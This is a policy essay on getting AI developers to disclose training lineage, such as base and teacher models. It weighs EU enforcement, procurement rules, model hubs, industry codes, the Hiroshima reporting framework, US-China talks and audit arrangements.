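| Cloud platforms | Developers whose models they host | Contract terms, sometimes the weights | Hosting |
| Industry codes | Companies that choose to sign | Mostly the members' own word | Membership |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Volunteers in eligible countries | Complaints from outsiders | A listing and a logo |

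### Access to the EU market

The EU treats developers A and B alike if both offer their models there. In August 2026, it sent its first requests for information to companies in the US, Asia and Europe. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of questions, one on safety and one on copyright and transparency. The second set was mainly for providers that had neither joined voluntary talks with the AI Office nor published a training summary. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office now expects companies to have their documents ready and a representative in place.

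Anyone can see when a whole summary is missing, but a teacher model's name missing from a completed summary is much harder to spot. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker connected to the Dublin researchers who graded the first summaries, lists 46 models without a summary. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, about one for each company that received a request. Enforcement will therefore probably produce more summaries fairly soon, but it may take much longer to make them complete.

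The maximum fine for most large companies is 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also take a model off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said in September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about security incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and a recall for leaving one field blank would be disproportionate. But a company that earns 15% of its turnover in the EU would lose sales worth five times the maximum fine if it were shut out of that market for a year, so the threat could matter if a provider refused to file at all.

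A developer can also leave. If the EU market is worth m to a developer, the most that hiding can cost it is

the smaller of p × S and m

If m is only 0.8, a developer facing an expected penalty of 2.5 will withdraw from the market and keep hiding its training lineage. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away and sells little in Europe is more likely to do this than large American companies, which earn a lot there.

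Meta has already withheld models from Europe, though mainly because of a dispute over data protection. In 2024 it kept its image-reading Llama models out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and the Llama 3.2 licence denied companies based there the right to use them. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the provider, so it must make the disclosures even though it may know almost nothing about the model's lineage. This rule does give European companies a reason to prefer models whose developers have filed disclosures.

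EU rules may also affect what companies do elsewhere. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*, reports that companies filing under the voluntary Hiroshima framework emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, though this is only the companies' own account. Even without such an effect, a published summary can be useful abroad because customers in any country can read it.

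### Government purchasing

A government buyer can reject any bid that leaves the lineage fields blank, so it doesn't have to search for developers that haven't disclosed. In the game, a contract worth b to each developer that discloses has the same effect as a penalty of b on each developer that hides its lineage. The contract has no effect on developers that don't sell to governments.

Purchasing rules can also discourage honesty. Early in 2025 Australia, Taiwan and several US states barred DeepSeek from government devices. Such a ban is easy to enforce against DeepSeek's own app, but a product built on DeepSeek's open weights may carry another company's name. If a similar ban covers derivative models, a supplier that admits to using DeepSeek will lose the contract, so it has a reason to lie and hope nobody finds out. South Korea's contest for national models had the same flaw, since the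 government eliminated Naver over an image encoder that the company had disclosed.

It would be better to judge whether a bidder has disclosed its model's lineage separately from whether that lineage is acceptable. Every bidder would have to submit a complete statement of lineage, and a false one would bar it from public contracts for several years. Each agency would say in advance which origins it accepts for which uses. A defence ministry might exclude a model built on a foreign base model, while a parks department might accept it. The supplier would still have a reason to lie to the defence ministry, but not to agencies that would accept the model.

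Paying employees to expose false claims raises the chance of detection more than most other arrangements do. In the US, a company that makes false claims to the federal government can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who sues on the government's behalf can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers. If the loss were $20 million, the engineer who knows where the 200,000 answers came from could receive up to $18 million.

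### Model hubs and cloud platforms

Hugging Face already has a field for a model's base model and another for whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version. Both are optional, and many uploaders leave them blank. The site could require both fields and accept "none" and "unknown" as answers.

A hub is unusually well placed to check these answers because it holds the weights of both the new model and most of its possible base models. It wouldn't have to check every upload, because the 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues annotated were about 0.3% of those in their data but accounted for about half of all downloads. If a comparison of weights contradicts the declared base model, the hub could ask for an explanation, then add a warning label or remove the model from search results. A mild sanction like this could be enough because false answers would probably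 be detected.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all publish weights on Hugging Face, so a hub's rules reach the large Chinese developers more directly than most other arrangements do. If Hugging Face required them to name the base model for each upload, they could move to ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, but they would lose many foreign users, and avoiding the requirement would hardly justify that loss. The hub's operators still couldn't tell which model had generated the training data, and developers of closed models don't upload their weights.

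Cloud platforms could require a lineage statement in their hosting contracts for some of those closed models and show it to customers. Fireworks AI, which hosted Kimi K2.5 for Cursor, presumably knew which model it was running when Cursor's customers did not. But platforms compete to host popular models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in developers whose models they sell, so platforms are unlikely to be strict unless their competitors have to be as well. EU law already makes online marketplaces collect traders' names and contact details before letting them sell, and lawmakers could place a similar duty on platforms that sell access to models.

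### Industry codes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Repeated interaction should help most in a small group like this, whose members all release models regularly, because each can respond when another doesn't disclose. But all six companies are American, and they own many of the models that others most want to distil. If they agreed on a rule about naming teacher models, Chinese developers would probably see it as a way to protect the members' own products. If they refused to deal with companies that broke the rule, competition authorities might object too.

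Some Chinese companies have joined codes with a broader membership. Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul in 2024. The signatories promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, except where revealing sensitive commercial information would do disproportionate harm. A developer could easily use that exception to keep the name of a teacher model secret. The EU's Code of Practice has a more useful entry for base models, but neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was among its first signatories.

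### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in 2023. As part of it, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has published voluntary reports from companies on how they manage AI risks since February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution review (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), counts 24 reports by late November 2025. Japanese organisations filed nine, American ones seven, and Canadian and German ones two each. One each came from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. The filers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a South Korean preparatory school. Meta, Mistral, xAI and IBM did not file, although IBM came first in the transparency index.

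No Chinese company filed, and one based in China couldn't have, because filing is open only to organisations based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI or a jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China is none of these.

The reports contain little about training data. OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* calls practices "inconsistent" and says some open-weight models come with thorough documentation, while other developers disclose less, especially those that sell to businesses. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* adds that these companies disclose information mainly through contracts. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored highest in the transparency index, which seems to conflict with these findings, but that group was very small, and a company can tell its customers much that it doesn't publish.

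The questions are part of the problem. Many of the 39 take the form "Does your organization do X?", and Bogen and colleagues found that the answers tended to be general and hard to verify. For example, companies said they had privacy policies but gave little detail on how they obscure personal information in training data. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and only one focused mainly on models. Questions about the whole organisation don't suit lineage, which differs between models.

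The framework also has almost no means of enforcement. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations must attest that their answers are accurate, but OECD staff check only that each organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list if the information turns out to be inaccurate, but this would be a minor embarrassment for a company like Google.

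Participants strongly oppose ranking the reports because they think it would penalise honesty. A company that admits a gap could indeed rank below one that answers vaguely. But without comparisons, a company gains little from a good report. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework filed a report themselves. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding.

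Participation is growing. The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, and OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic and the large Chinese developers were not on that first list. The new version has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI. The section for model developers would be a sensible place to ask which models they started from and which models generated their training data. Even unverified, the answers would be easier to compare than the current reports.

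### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Few of these arrangements have much power over Chinese developers, so the US and Chinese governments may have to reach their own agreement. In July 2026, officials from the US Commerce Department met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments. This account of their reply comes from one unnamed US official, and neither government responded to requests for comment.

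That reply is more conciliatory than Beijing's public denials because it accepts that some distillation could be wrongful. But it may not lead to much, because the American companies' clearest complaint is breach of contract. Chinese officials could agree to act against theft and then find none.

Contact between the US and China was already difficult. Chinese technology companies refused to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress, who arrived as the US government was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. The US agencies published their joint advisory in September, but later that month presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue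 and incident channel*).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety. Trump said that the US opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). None of these accounts mentions an agreement on distillation or on disclosing lineage. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

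The incident channel might be a better place to start than a general agreement on disclosure. If researchers found a backdoor in a widely used open-weight model, the American and Chinese governments could ask each other which major products in their countries descend from it, and nobody would have to admit to distillation. Both sides would have something to gain, since American companies build on Kimi and Chinese companies build on Llama.

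### Disclosure without an accusation of theft

Teacher models are harder to deal with than base models, because naming one can be evidence that the developer breached the owner's terms. The EU's form sensibly asks for the teacher's name without asking whether its owner gave permission. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms are public, so neutral wording doesn't protect a developer that names one of their models.

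An amnesty could cover models released before a fixed date. Unlike a low compulsory fee, it wouldn't make future distillation cheaper, as long as that date came before the announcement. But developers may expect a second amnesty. If they think there is a 50% chance of one before anybody catches them, the expected cost of hiding a new teacher halves, from €4.5 million to €2.25 million in the earlier example.

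It is also unclear who could grant an amnesty. The White House can promise not to impose sanctions, but the next president could reverse that. The contract claims belong to the American companies, which would probably want payment, or at least details of how the developer obtained the answers. A Chinese company that took part would also contradict its government's public position. A broad amnesty therefore seems unlikely for now, though two companies could settle privately, much as Moonshot and Cursor had an agreement outside the standard licence.

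Confidential exchange between regulators may be more realistic. Tax authorities already send each other information about foreigners' bank accounts, on condition that the recipient keeps it confidential and uses it mainly for tax. RegFollower reports that members of the OECD's Global Forum have identified €135 billion in additional tax revenue since 2009. AI regulators could similarly collect lineage statements from developers in their own countries and answer specific questions from foreign regulators, such as whether two models share a base.

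The comparison has limits. Almost every government wants to find its own residents' hidden money, so each gains from the information it receives. But a government that received lineage statements would mostly learn about the conduct of other countries' companies. The Chinese government would also have little reason to trust American officials to keep a teacher model's name from the sanctions office.

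A neutral organisation in a country such as Switzerland or Singapore could hold the names and release only "yes" or "no" answers. M's developer had to write "unknown" when asked whether M shared a base model with the closed rival, and such an organisation could answer that question. But M's base model is public, so a "yes" would also reveal the rival's. The rival's owner might refuse to take part for that reason, unless its customers or regulators insisted.

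### Passing the data through someone else

Instead of leaving a strict market, a developer could buy its data from an intermediary. Suppose a small company in a third country collects the rival's 200,000 answers and sells them to M's developer as "expert-reviewed training examples". The developer can truthfully say that it never had an account with the rival or queried its model. If the seller doesn't reveal where the answers came from, the developer can also write "unknown" on its lineage statement.

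Regulators can make this less attractive by requiring developers to justify the answer "unknown". M's developer would have to show that it had asked the seller whether a model wrote the data and, if so, which one. If the seller refused to answer, the developer would write "withheld by supplier" and name the seller. This would drive customers away from sellers whose business depends on hiding their sources, with little effect on honest ones. A seller could still lie, but an auditor would know which company to investigate.

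Developers can also use intermediaries to stay below a threshold. M's continued pretraining used 40% as much computation as the base model, which exceeded the one-third threshold in EU guidelines and made its developer a provider. If two companies with the same owner had split the work, with one adding 25% and the other 15%, neither would have crossed the threshold. The simplest remedy is to count linked companies as one, as competition and tax authorities often do.

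### What accounting and auditing suggest

More than 140 jurisdictions require most listed companies to use international accounting standards, so investors can compare companies from different countries more easily. Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz found in 2013 that when the EU adopted the standards, shares became easier to trade mainly in five countries that had also strengthened enforcement at about the same time. A common form for AI training lineage would likewise help when somebody checks it. If the EU, California and China all accepted the same form, developers would save some paperwork, but they could still give whatever answers they wanted to a regulator that never asked for supporting records.

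Checking would also be cheaper if each country accepted the others' audits. M's developer could then show its logs and invoices to one auditor instead of three, which would reduce the chance of a leak. This is hard without trust, as the case of Chinese companies listed in New York shows. For more than a decade, China prevented the US body that oversees auditors from fully inspecting the firms that audited those companies. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which the companies could be removed from American exchanges, and in 2022 China allowed the inspections. In the first round, American inspectors examined eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven.

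A country should accept foreign audits only if it can inspect a sample of them itself. The EU could recognise a lineage audit done in China, or China one done in the EU, if officials from the side accepting the audit could occasionally repeat part of the work on site. Both sides would worry about spying, and a developer might let foreign officials see its invoices but not its weights. The invoices would still be enough to check whether M's contractors exist. However, it took the threat of losing access to American investors to open the Chinese auditors' files, and no government has yet made a comparable threat over lineage.
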